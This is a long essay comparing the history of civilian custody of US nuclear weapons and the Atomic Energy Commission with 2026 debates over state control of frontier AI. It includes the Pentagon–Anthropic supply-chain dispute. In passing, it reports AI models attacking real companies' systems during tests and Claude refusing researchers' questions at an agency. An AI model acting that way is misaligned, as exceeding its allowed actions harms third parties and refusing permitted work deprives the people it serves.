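Eisenhower also loosened the President's control over use, though by much less. In April 1956 he authorised the armed forces in advance to use nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States, under rules approved by the Secretaries of State and Defense, because a bomber attack might leave no time to ask him. In the same month, after a practice alert in 1955 had shown serious delays in the old procedure, he agreed that all the Commission's remaining finished weapons would pass to the military automatically if certain commanders declared a defence emergency. For almost four years, a general could have obtained every bomb in the country without a specific order from the President, although he would still have needed authority to use most of them. In March 1960 a new agreement required an order for the transfer from the Joint Chiefs or someone above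 them, with a code word to prove that it was genuine.

Bombs at allied bases in Europe caused more alarm in Congress. American law required American custody, and the State and Defense Departments took this to mean that nobody could get at a weapon without authorisation except by force. This was easy to arrange for short-range missiles, because the American custodian kept the capsule, or the plug that armed the warhead, until the order came. The Thor and Jupiter missiles had to be ready too quickly for this, so their launch required an American's key as well as an ally's. Alert aircraft were harder to control, because by 1960 allied planes were standing ready to take off within fifteen minutes with American bombs attached.

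Members of the Joint Committee disagreed about whether this was still custody. Representative Chet Holifield thought an American guard beside a parked plane might be enough, but not once the plane had taken off. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States lost exclusive custody as soon as the bomb was on the plane. Holifield led a group to Europe to inspect the arrangements. In its report in early 1961, the group accused the Department of Defense of ignoring the intent of the law and failing to keep the Committee informed. Its recommendations included a "permissive action link" on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

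A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The crew can store, load and fly with the weapon, but cannot arm it until someone higher up sends the code. President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in NATO Europe in June 1962. In 1965 President Johnson confirmed that they should go on American as well as allied weapons there, starting with those on alert. By then there were more than 5,900 nuclear weapons in western Europe, and no civilian agency could have kept a custodian beside each of them. The Pentagon's historians concluded that the Defense Department had won the battle for custody but was "soon to lose the war for control of nuclear weapons".

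The locks replaced a safeguard that new weapon designs had removed. The Commission could withhold the capsule only while it was a separate part. By the late 1950s manufacturers were sealing the fissile material inside many weapons, and missiles stood ready in silos and submarines with their warheads attached. Removing the warheads would have made the missiles useless in a surprise attack. The locks let crews keep complete weapons while a higher authority held the codes.

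The locks did not restore the Commission's old role, however, because release codes came down the military chain of command on the President's authority, and no separate civilian agency had to hand anything over. Neither the locks nor the Commission's earlier custody restrained the President.

### What civilian custody had achieved

Civilian custody was most useful in its first four years, when the bombs had no coded locks, the services were feuding, and nobody had settled the procedures for an atomic war. An officer who wanted to use a bomb on his own initiative would first have had to take it from the Commission's custodians. Nobody can know whether any officer would have tried, but Truman plainly thought the risk worth guarding against. He had seen in August 1945 how much choice an order could leave to the men who held the bombs.

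*Guarding the guardians*, a study of how custody policy evolved, treats the dispute as the first test of "assertive" civilian control, in which civilians control the weapons directly rather than trusting officers to obey. By that standard the Act did well in 1948 and less well in 1951. The Commission could not block a transfer, and Dean learned of the first one only after Truman had decided on it. Still, the law required the President to direct every transfer. Eisenhower personally signed each authorisation and limited where the weapons could go, and his staff kept the numbers on a separate sheet so few people would see them. If the services had owned the bombs from the beginning, they could have moved many of them without asking the President.

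Civilian custody reduced military readiness only slightly at first, because assembling the bombs took far longer than handing them over. The effect grew as warning times fell from hours to minutes, which is why Eisenhower accepted the arguments that Truman had rejected in 1948. Those arguments had hardly changed since Forrestal made them, but by 1953 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and aircraft to deliver them.

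The President's control over nuclear weapons was weakest in the years between civilian custody and the introduction of locks. By mid-1959 the armed forces held more than 8,000 nuclear weapons without any civilian custodian, and Kennedy did not order the first locks until 1962. During those years, the President's control over the use of most American weapons depended on officers following procedure.

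## The Commission's record, 1947 to 1974

The armed forces gradually took custody of the Commission's bombs, but the Commission kept the reactors, separation plants and weapons laboratories for 28 years. Its civilian managers had far more say over these than they ever had over custody of the bombs, so their record in running the programme is the better test of whether civilian control changed what the government did with the atom.

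### Lilienthal's confirmation

Truman was proud that his five nominees were nonpartisan. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, four were registered Republicans and the chairman, David Lilienthal, was an independent. Lilienthal had run the Tennessee Valley Authority. Sumner Pike was a businessman, Lewis Strauss a banker and William Waymack a newspaper editor. Robert Bacher, a physicist from Los Alamos, was the only scientist.

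Truman had appointed the commissioners during a Senate recess, so they took over the programme before the Senate had confirmed them. By the time the confirmation hearings began in January 1947, the Republicans had won control of Congress, but the fiercest opponent of the chairman, David Lilienthal, was a Democrat. Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee had quarrelled with Lilienthal for years over jobs and contracts at the Tennessee Valley Authority, and now suggested that he was sympathetic to communism. Robert Taft, a leading Republican, called Lilienthal soft on communism and too fond of power.

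Vandenberg defended Lilienthal, and the Senate confirmed him on 9 April by 50 votes to 31. Six days earlier the commissioners had told Truman how few bombs the country had. For its first three months, the Commission was trying to repair a programme that had run down since the war, while its chairman answered questions about his loyalty.

The fight had little to do with atomic policy, but the commissioners learned from it that they needed protectors in Congress and that either party could accuse them of being weak on security.

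### Weapons first

The Act required the Commission to make weapons and to encourage peaceful uses. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that peaceful uses were secondary under the 1946 law, and that the Commission put off major civilian projects until the weapons programme was sound. Robert Oppenheimer, chairman of the General Advisory Committee, later testified that its scientists had agreed early in 1947, without debate and with some melancholy, that the Commission's main job was to provide many good atomic weapons.

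Most of the Commission's early budget went to fissile material and weapons. The weapons share is hard to state as a percentage because the Commission accounted for the two under separate headings. Nearly all the plutonium and enriched uranium went to bombs, so the weapons heading alone understates the share.

The White House wanted the Commission to concentrate on weapons. General Nichols recalled that Truman summoned him and Lilienthal in March 1948 and told Lilienthal to give up putting a bottle of milk on every doorstep and get down to making atomic weapons.

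Hewlett and Duncan's official history of these years centres on the Commission's shift from hopes for peaceful uses of atomic energy to a programme that served national security. By the end of 1952 the Commission had greatly enlarged its set of production plants, but it had only about a dozen experimental or research reactors. It was also funding the work of hundreds of nuclear scientists in their own laboratories, which the Army would probably have been slower to do. By the middle of 1953 the stockpile had passed 1,100 bombs.

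Lilienthal's critics still thought he was doing too little. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa accused him of "incredible mismanagement", citing, among other things, a few grams of uranium missing from a laboratory near Chicago and a Commission fellowship that had gone to a communist student. The Joint Committee spent the summer investigating the charges, and its majority eventually rejected them, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb.

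### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Adding fuel makes the bomb more powerful, so its power has no natural upper limit. In 1949 physicists expected a weapon perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They called it the Super, and Los Alamos had studied it on a small scale since the war.

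The design then under study needed tritium, which barely exists in nature. A reactor uses one neutron to make each atom of tritium or plutonium, but a plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much. Making a kilogram of tritium therefore meant giving up roughly 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about a dozen bombs of the Nagasaki type. A crash programme would have reduced the supply of proven bombs to pursue a design that might not work.

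Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. Within weeks Strauss was urging his fellow commissioners to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller, physicists at laboratories the Commission funded, were lobbying for it. The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for advice.

The Committee met from 28 to 30 October. Eight of the nine members attended, and all eight opposed an all-out effort, though they thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They objected that its only likely targets were large cities, and that the United States could already answer a Soviet attack with atomic bombs. They wanted more fissile material and smaller weapons for the battlefield.

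Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to promise never to build the weapon, but Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi thought the promise should depend on the Soviet Union. Fermi and Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge, and argued that anyone who broke it would be exposed because a test could be detected.

The commissioners split three to two when they reported to Truman in November. Lilienthal, Pike and Henry Smyth, a physicist who had replaced Bacher, opposed the programme. Strauss and Gordon Dean, McMahon's former law partner, supported it, though Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government privately first.

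McMahon, who had fought to keep officers off the Commission, was now chairman of the Joint Committee and pressed harder for the Super than almost anyone. He wrote to Truman that disaster would be nearly certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. The services took up the question later. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told the scientists in October that the weapon's main value might be psychological. By January the Chiefs held that the country could not accept a Soviet monopoly of it, although they did not ask for a crash programme.

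The public knew nothing about the hydrogen bomb until Edwin Johnson, the senator who had sponsored the May–Johnson bill, mentioned it on television on 1 November 1949. Truman was furious. He named Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson as a special committee to advise him.

| Body | What it could do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | Advise the Commission; it had no appeal | Against an all-out programme |
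| The Commission | Do research on its own authority, but make weapons only on the President's direction | Three to two against |
| The armed forces | State military needs and take disputes to the President | In favour by January |
| Joint Committee | Demand information, question officials and write laws, but not order a weapon | Leaders strongly in favour |
| The President | Decide | In favour |

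On 31 January 1950 the three men brought Truman a recommendation to go ahead. Lilienthal had signed it but spoke against it, asking for a wider review of the country's reliance on atomic weapons. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman cut him short. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman then announced that the Commission would continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March, after Britain arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, he told the Commission to prepare for production.

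The old design never worked. Calculations in 1950 showed that it would need far more tritium than expected, and only a new idea from Stanislaw Ulam and Teller in early 1951 made the weapon practical. The United States tested the new design on 1 November 1952. Hewlett and Duncan had seen all the records, but in 1972 they still could not explain how the designs differed, and they had to invent the name "New Super" because the real one was secret.

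Nobody can say whether restraint would have worked, because Truman never tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed. The best evidence against it comes from the memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon and later became a dissident. He wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness. But his judgement mostly concerns a halt by one side. The scientists had also argued that the United States would be safe without the weapon even if the Soviet Union built it.

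On the narrower question of control, the system worked as Congress had designed it, with an elected civilian hearing conflicting advice and making the decision. But civilian control did not restrain the programme. The people who pushed hardest for the Super, including Strauss, Teller and McMahon, were mostly civilians. In 1946 both sides had tended to assume that soldiers would want more weapons and civilians fewer, but that assumption was a poor guide in 1949.

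In December 1953 the Commission, now chaired by Strauss, suspended the security clearance of Oppenheimer, one of its advisers. The charges, signed by Nichols, the Commission's general manager, included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. In June 1954 the commissioners voted four to one against restoring the clearance. The majority said they relied on his character and associations, not his opinions. Even so, any scientist who read the charges could see that giving unwelcome advice might put a clearance at risk. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022.

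### The Joint Committee as overseer and advocate

The Joint Committee had nine members from each house, no more than five of them from the same party. All bills on atomic energy went to it. The Act gave it the right to be kept informed, and it could also hold secret hearings, hire its own experts and use the Commission's information. After 1954 the Commission needed a law, which had to go through the Committee, before it could ask for money to build a new plant.

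This combination of powers was unusual. Most committees learn what an agency has done after the event, but this one could intervene while the commissioners were still deciding. It also reported the same bill to both chambers, and its members then settled any differences between the versions the chambers passed. Because most of the evidence was secret, neither house had other members who knew enough to contradict the committee.

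There is a good case that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became an advocate for the programme. It pressed for more fissile material whichever party was in charge, and for nuclear submarines and government-built power reactors. Its staff were as committed as its members. William Borden, its former executive director, wrote the letter to the FBI that led to the Oppenheimer case.

The Joint Committee's membership changed in the same direction. In 1947 none of its nine senators came from Tennessee, Washington or New Mexico, the states with the main wartime sites. By 1971 all three states had a senator on it. Three more came from Nevada, which had a test site, and Missouri and Colorado, which each had a weapons factory. Senators whose voters work in the plants have a reason not to close them, though these six may have asked for seats because they knew the subject.

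The Committee did exercise real oversight, mainly when it suspected the Commission or the Pentagon of hiding something. Its complaints about allied bases led to coded locks on weapons in Europe. It was much less willing to ask whether the country needed so many bombs, or whether a reactor it wanted built was safe.

### Public plants, private operators

The Commission kept the Army's practice of hiring companies and universities to run government-owned plants, and extended it to new sites. The University of California, which ran Los Alamos, wanted to give up Sandia, where the non-nuclear parts of bombs were engineered. Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take Sandia over, and an AT&T subsidiary did so in 1949 without profit. Du Pont built and ran the Savannah River plant in South Carolina for a fee of one dollar. The plant made tritium and plutonium from the 1950s.

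Under a typical contract, the government paid the operator's costs and, usually, a fixed fee. The operator hired the workers and managed the site, while a small Commission office checked the work. This let the government use experienced industrial managers who would not have joined the civil service. The government carried the financial risk, and some operators also received other benefits. General Electric, for example, agreed to run Hanford in 1946 on the understanding that the government would build it a reactor laboratory in New York State.

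The arrangement had weaknesses. An operator could leave, as the chemical company Monsanto did in 1947 when it gave up the Oak Ridge research laboratory. The Commission had to find a replacement while the laboratory's future was in doubt. Most of the people who understood the plants worked for the contractors, so officials often had to judge an operator's work from what the operator told them. Contractors' scientists were also free to lobby. After the hydrogen bomb decision, Lawrence and Teller lobbied again, this time for a second weapons laboratory, which the Commission opened in 1952 at Livermore, California, under Lawrence's university.

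The commissioners had complete formal power over all of this. They owned the material, could inspect any site and could end any contract. But they and General Electric both knew that the Commission could not easily run Hanford without General Electric or another company like it.

### The break with Britain and Canada

British and Canadian scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, neither Britain nor the United States could use it against a third country without the other's consent, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. Congress did not know about either agreement when it passed the Act. The law's ban on sharing restricted data ended most of the exchange, and McMahon later said he would have written a different law if he had seen the agreements.

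The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. That spring, senators on the Joint Committee learned to their dismay that Britain still had a veto over American use of the bomb. The two governments and Canada reached an unsigned understanding in January 1948. Britain gave up the veto and let the United States have most of the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years. In exchange it got limited technical information, none of it on weapons.

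Some opposed even this much cooperation. Later in 1948 Cyril Smith, a metallurgist on the General Advisory Committee, was due to discuss plutonium with British scientists, and Strauss and Hickenlooper objected that the subject was too close to bomb-making. Hewlett and Duncan date the breakdown of cooperation to this affair. Talks on a fuller partnership began again in 1949 but collapsed after Fuchs's arrest in February 1950.

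Fuchs did most of his damage before the Act took effect, too early for the ban to prevent it. His case still seemed to justify the ban, because he had come to Los Alamos with the British team. The ban made Britain spend time and money repeating work that Americans had already done, but Britain still tested its own bomb in October 1952. Canada, which did not want a bomb, kept its own research reactor and went on supplying uranium. Congress eased the rules in 1954 and restored close cooperation on weapons with Britain in 1958.

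### Private reactors and a conflict of duties

By 1953 the ban on private reactors had begun to look like a handicap. The Soviet Union and Britain were planning nuclear power stations, and Eisenhower was offering to share peaceful technology with other countries. Congress voted to replace the Act in 1954, by 231 to 154 in the House and 57 to 28 in the Senate.

Under the new law companies could build and own reactors with a licence from the Commission, get access to secret information about reactors and patent civilian inventions. The government kept its monopoly on weapons. It also still owned the reactor fuel, which it leased to the companies, and did not allow private ownership of it until 1964.

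The 1954 law required the Commission both to encourage a nuclear power industry and to protect the public from it, and these duties conflicted. Mazuzan and Walker describe regulation as one of the Commission's three main functions, alongside weapons and the promotion of industry. The same five commissioners were responsible for all three.

The problem appeared within two years, at a reactor near Detroit. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build a fast breeder there, a type of reactor that can produce more fissile material than it uses. The Commission's safety advisers reported that they lacked the information to be sure it would be safe at that site. The Commission kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit anyway, saying that the group could settle the remaining doubts before it asked to operate the reactor. The car workers' union and others sued, but the Supreme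 Court ruled for the Commission in 1961. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

In 1957 Congress made the Commission's safety advisers a permanent body, required the Commission to publish their reports on reactors, and required public hearings. But the same law limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. Companies had said they would not build reactors without the limit. A Commission study that year had estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage.

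The Commission's secret work received no such correction. In December 1949 operators at Hanford released radioactive iodine over nearby towns to test methods for detecting Soviet plants, and the public did not learn of it until 1986. An April 1947 memorandum had instructed Commission staff to withhold documents on human radiation experiments that might provoke lawsuits or hurt public opinion. Szilard had seen this danger in the May–Johnson bill. It is hard to argue that the Army would have been more open.

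In 1961 the commissioners separated the regulatory staff from the general manager, though both still answered to them. Critics continued to attack the Commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and the choice of sites. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Commission had not properly applied the new environmental law. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972, some of the Commission's own experts testified that they doubted its safety rules.

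By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. Supporters wanted a regulator the public would trust, and the 1973 oil crisis had made Congress eager for a single agency to develop new sources of energy. The Energy Reorganization Act, passed that October, abolished the Commission, and two successor agencies took over on 19 January 1975.

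Congress kept the weapons programme under civilian management. It asked for a study of whether to give the work to the Pentagon, but the study advised against it, and the programme passed to another civilian agency along with its contractors and laboratories.

### Who does this work now

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. Weapons and research went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which Congress merged into the new Department of Energy in 1977. Congress abolished the Joint Committee the same year and divided its work among several committees in each house.

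| Function | Before 1975 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing, making and maintaining warheads | The Commission | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Coordination with the armed forces | Military Liaison Committee | Nuclear Weapons Council |
| Licensing civilian reactors | The Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Oversight in Congress | Joint Committee | Several committees in each house |

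The National Nuclear Security Administration, which dates from 2000, is a semi-autonomous part of the Energy Department. It runs eight sites in seven states and works with the Pentagon through the Nuclear Weapons Council (Congressional Research Service, 2024). *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), updated in July, still describes it as semi-autonomous within the department. The agency requested $32.8 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $27.4 billion for weapons.

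According to a copy of the US Code on CustomsMobile, a law of December 2025 moved at least one provision on nuclear weapons from the part of the code on war and national defence to the part on the armed forces. The move did not change who runs the programme.

The contractor system has also survived. The National Nuclear Security Administration has extended a Honeywell subsidiary's contract to run Sandia, possibly until April 2037, without inviting other bids. The extension could be worth about $63.55 billion, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*. The agency now has more work to check, but its own staff fell from 1,991 to 1,755 between late 2024 and early 2026, according to congressional auditors cited in Defense Daily's *GAO*.

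Proposals to move the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) come up regularly. Lobsenz's *Key Senators Protest NNSA Move* reports that senators of both parties once objected to a White House plan to consider putting the agency under the Pentagon. They thought it needed fixing but not military control. A 2018 Senate bill would have reduced the Energy Secretary's control over the agency, but Congress dropped the idea after the White House and the Secretary opposed it.

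The latest proposal is *President Trump should secure America's nuclear future*, in which two former officials, Miller and Rose (2026), call for a separate agency that reports directly to the President. They argue that the Energy Department has too many other concerns, although defence accounts for 76% of its budget request, and that their plan would strengthen presidential accountability without weakening civilian control. Their case for a clearer chain of command is reasonable, but they wrongly present the old Commission as an agency whose only mission was the arsenal. It also promoted and regulated a civilian industry, and Congress abolished it largely because those two jobs conflicted.

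The regulator has changed more than the weapons agency. In May 2025 Trump ordered an overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in one of four executive orders on nuclear energy he signed that day. In November 2026 the House passed bills that would change the role of the commission's safety advisers and drop the required hearing on some licences when nobody affected asks for one (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). Both safeguards date from the law Congress passed in 1957 after the dispute over the Detroit reactor.

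## Who holds frontier AI in 2026, and proposals for state control

In 1946 Congress was deciding what to do with plants and material that the government had already paid for. In 2026 the leading AI models belong to private companies, and the federal government is mostly a customer. The companies trained the models, keep the weights, and set the terms for anyone else's use.

A government that wanted to own frontier AI would therefore have to buy a company or seize one, a problem that hardly arose in 1946. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The Romanian newspaper gives two figures for the company's value, about $1.27 trillion and $1.5 trillion. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes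 a CNBC interviewer who put it at "almost $2 trillion". The Manhattan Project cost something over $30 billion in today's money to the end of 1945, less than half of what Anthropic raised.

### What the government can ask of the companies

The main federal rules for new frontier models are in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, officials secretly measure how capable AI models are in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

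Every NSA director so far has been a general or an admiral, so a military officer decides which commercial products are sensitive, somewhat as the Military Liaison Committee defined military applications. But an AI company can ignore the NSA director.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the order's 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework when the White House called companies in for a briefing, and that the White House would not say whether it would publish the document.

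On 29 September executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to stop calling the technology artificial intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* describes the accord's four layers of checks, three of them inside the company. Each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, outside auditors assess both, and a committee of the company's board reads their reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties.

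Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it alongside Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

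According to Townhall (2026), the force must report within 120 days, by 1 February 2027, on the technology's risks and the federal government's role in overseeing it. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its job as coordinating prosecutions and lawsuits that involve AI and dealing with Clayton's group. Congress did not create either body, and neither owns or runs a model.

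### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest parallel in 2026 to the old argument over custody of the bombs was a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The armed forces already had Claude on classified systems and wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company drop these limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined, and Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic.

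On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The decision barred the company's products from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Hegseth made the designation under two laws. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts reached different results.

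Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI and had no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court held that a supplier could be a risk without any ill will. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court thought it reasonable to fear that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to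 Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the court traced the order to a contract term Anthropic had refused rather than to its public advocacy. The court also excused the Pentagon for skipping steps that the law requires before it excludes a company.

The appeal also shows how custody of a model differs from custody of a bomb. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with ClaudeGov, the version it supplied to agencies, after they had installed it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. So the Pentagon's own copy, unlike a plutonium capsule, could still refuse orders, because Anthropic had influenced in training what the model would refuse to do.

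General Nichols complained in 1948 that a task with two masters might not get done, and the Pentagon made much the same case against Anthropic. But in 1948 the second master was a public commission that Truman could order to deliver a bomb, while in 2026 it was a private company with its own terms of use. Hegseth and Michael are civilians too, so the dispute did not set civilians against soldiers. Their best argument is that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide what its forces may lawfully do. Anthropic could answer that the government's lawyers largely decide what counts as lawful, and that much of their advice is secret. The Pentagon's remedy was harder to defend. It could have stopped buying Claude, as any customer can, without telling other companies not to use it in their work for the Pentagon.

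The outcome so far favours the Pentagon. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Michael was a little less definite on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker, he told CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war or supply chain activities, or for anything Anthropic had refused to do. Freedom Bunker also reports that the military had relied on Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

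Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. Since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases, though that is a small sample.

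### The Genesis Mission

The government does have its own AI programme, run by civilians. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department, a successor to the Atomic Energy Commission, to start the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research.

TRT World describes the core of the plan as a single platform that links the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services, AI agents and the government's large scientific datasets. The order gave the department 90 days to list the computing resources it could use, including through partnerships with industry, and 120 days to identify the first datasets and AI models. An initial version of the platform was due within 270 days, by August 2026. According to Particle.news' *Trump Launches DOE-Led ‘Genesis Mission’ to Unite Federal Data and Supercomputing*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright leads the work with his under secretary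 for science, Darío Gil, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, coordinates it.

The Genesis Mission falls far short of a state-held frontier AI. The government owns the laboratories' computers and the data, but the order does not give it the companies' models or stop others from building their own. Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* points out that the order names no budget, so the programme's size depends on what Congress provides or the department can move from elsewhere. The next President could also cancel it with a signature. Still, a civilian department with secure laboratories and experienced contractors is already doing AI work for the state, so it would be an obvious candidate to hold a frontier model if Congress ever wanted the state to have one.

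### Proposals for state ownership

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, made the best-known call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Fearing that China would get there first, it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would outdo the best human minds at every task. It wanted long-term federal contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest priority rating from the Secretary of Defense for their supplies. The proposal borrowed the Manhattan Project's funding and urgency but not its government ownership, so the models would have stayed in private hands. It did not settle who would run the programme.

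Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who holds McMahon's old Connecticut seat, came closer to proposing state control in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and to hand over their weights if the department asked for them. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would let companies keep their models, and mentions "potential nationalization" only as one of the options the department should develop for Congress in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise.

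Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, goes further in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, written the week Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real companies' systems during tests. He argues that AI's own builders compare it to nuclear weapons, and that no country lets a company own those. He doubts that companies or countries will restrain themselves, since each fears that a less careful rival would take the lead. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic in place of a stock market listing, though he admits the idea sounds outlandish. The listing has since gone ahead. A foreign purchase would also have needed clearance from Washington, which can block such deals on national security grounds.

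Daalder is right that governments ended up owning bombs and the material for them, although companies ran many of the American plants. His account is weaker on what state ownership achieved. State ownership kept the bombs away from private buyers but did not stop the race with the Soviet Union, which is the kind of failure he most fears for AI. He also notes that the barriers to building advanced AI are falling. If so, owning one company would not give a government control of the technology.

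Ackerman (2026), a national security journalist, argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the government should take the AI companies without paying their owners, who he thinks deserve nothing. Many readers had taken his earlier column in favour of nationalisation as a call for a bailout, and one pointed out that France paid huge sums to the owners of the firms it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman sees control of AI as a matter of sovereignty, because a few very rich men control a technology that he calls a weapon of mass destruction and that is becoming part of the security services. He proposes using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President make companies put government orders first.

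The Defense Production Act probably would not let the President take the models, because Congress let its original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A President would therefore need a new law. The Constitution would also require the government to compensate the owners, as even the 1946 Atomic Energy Act did. Ackerman's proposal also conflicts with his own purpose, because the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the President. In 2026 it would put the models at the disposal of the same administration whose security services he distrusts.

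Partial public ownership has supporters on both sides of American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, and in the spring of 2026 senior Trump officials were reportedly discussing shares or profit-sharing with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Why we need a TVA for AI*, by the business professor Kim, draws on the Tennessee Valley Authority, Lilienthal's old agency. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to take over a dam and factories that the government had begun building in Alabama during the First World War. Congress rejected the offer, and the Authority later expanded public control of the region's power. Kim describes similar calls for a larger public role in computing capacity, electricity and data, and in models for fusion, codebreaking and defence. He also mentions golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's decisions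 when public safety is at stake.

### The case against, and a regulator instead

Adam Thierer opposes all of these ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and government shares or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and says that both assume AI is too important to leave to competition. He mainly argues that markets find out which ideas work by letting many firms try them, and that officials with a stake in the industry would have to choose which firms and technical methods to back, which would harm innovation. He also fears for free speech, and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

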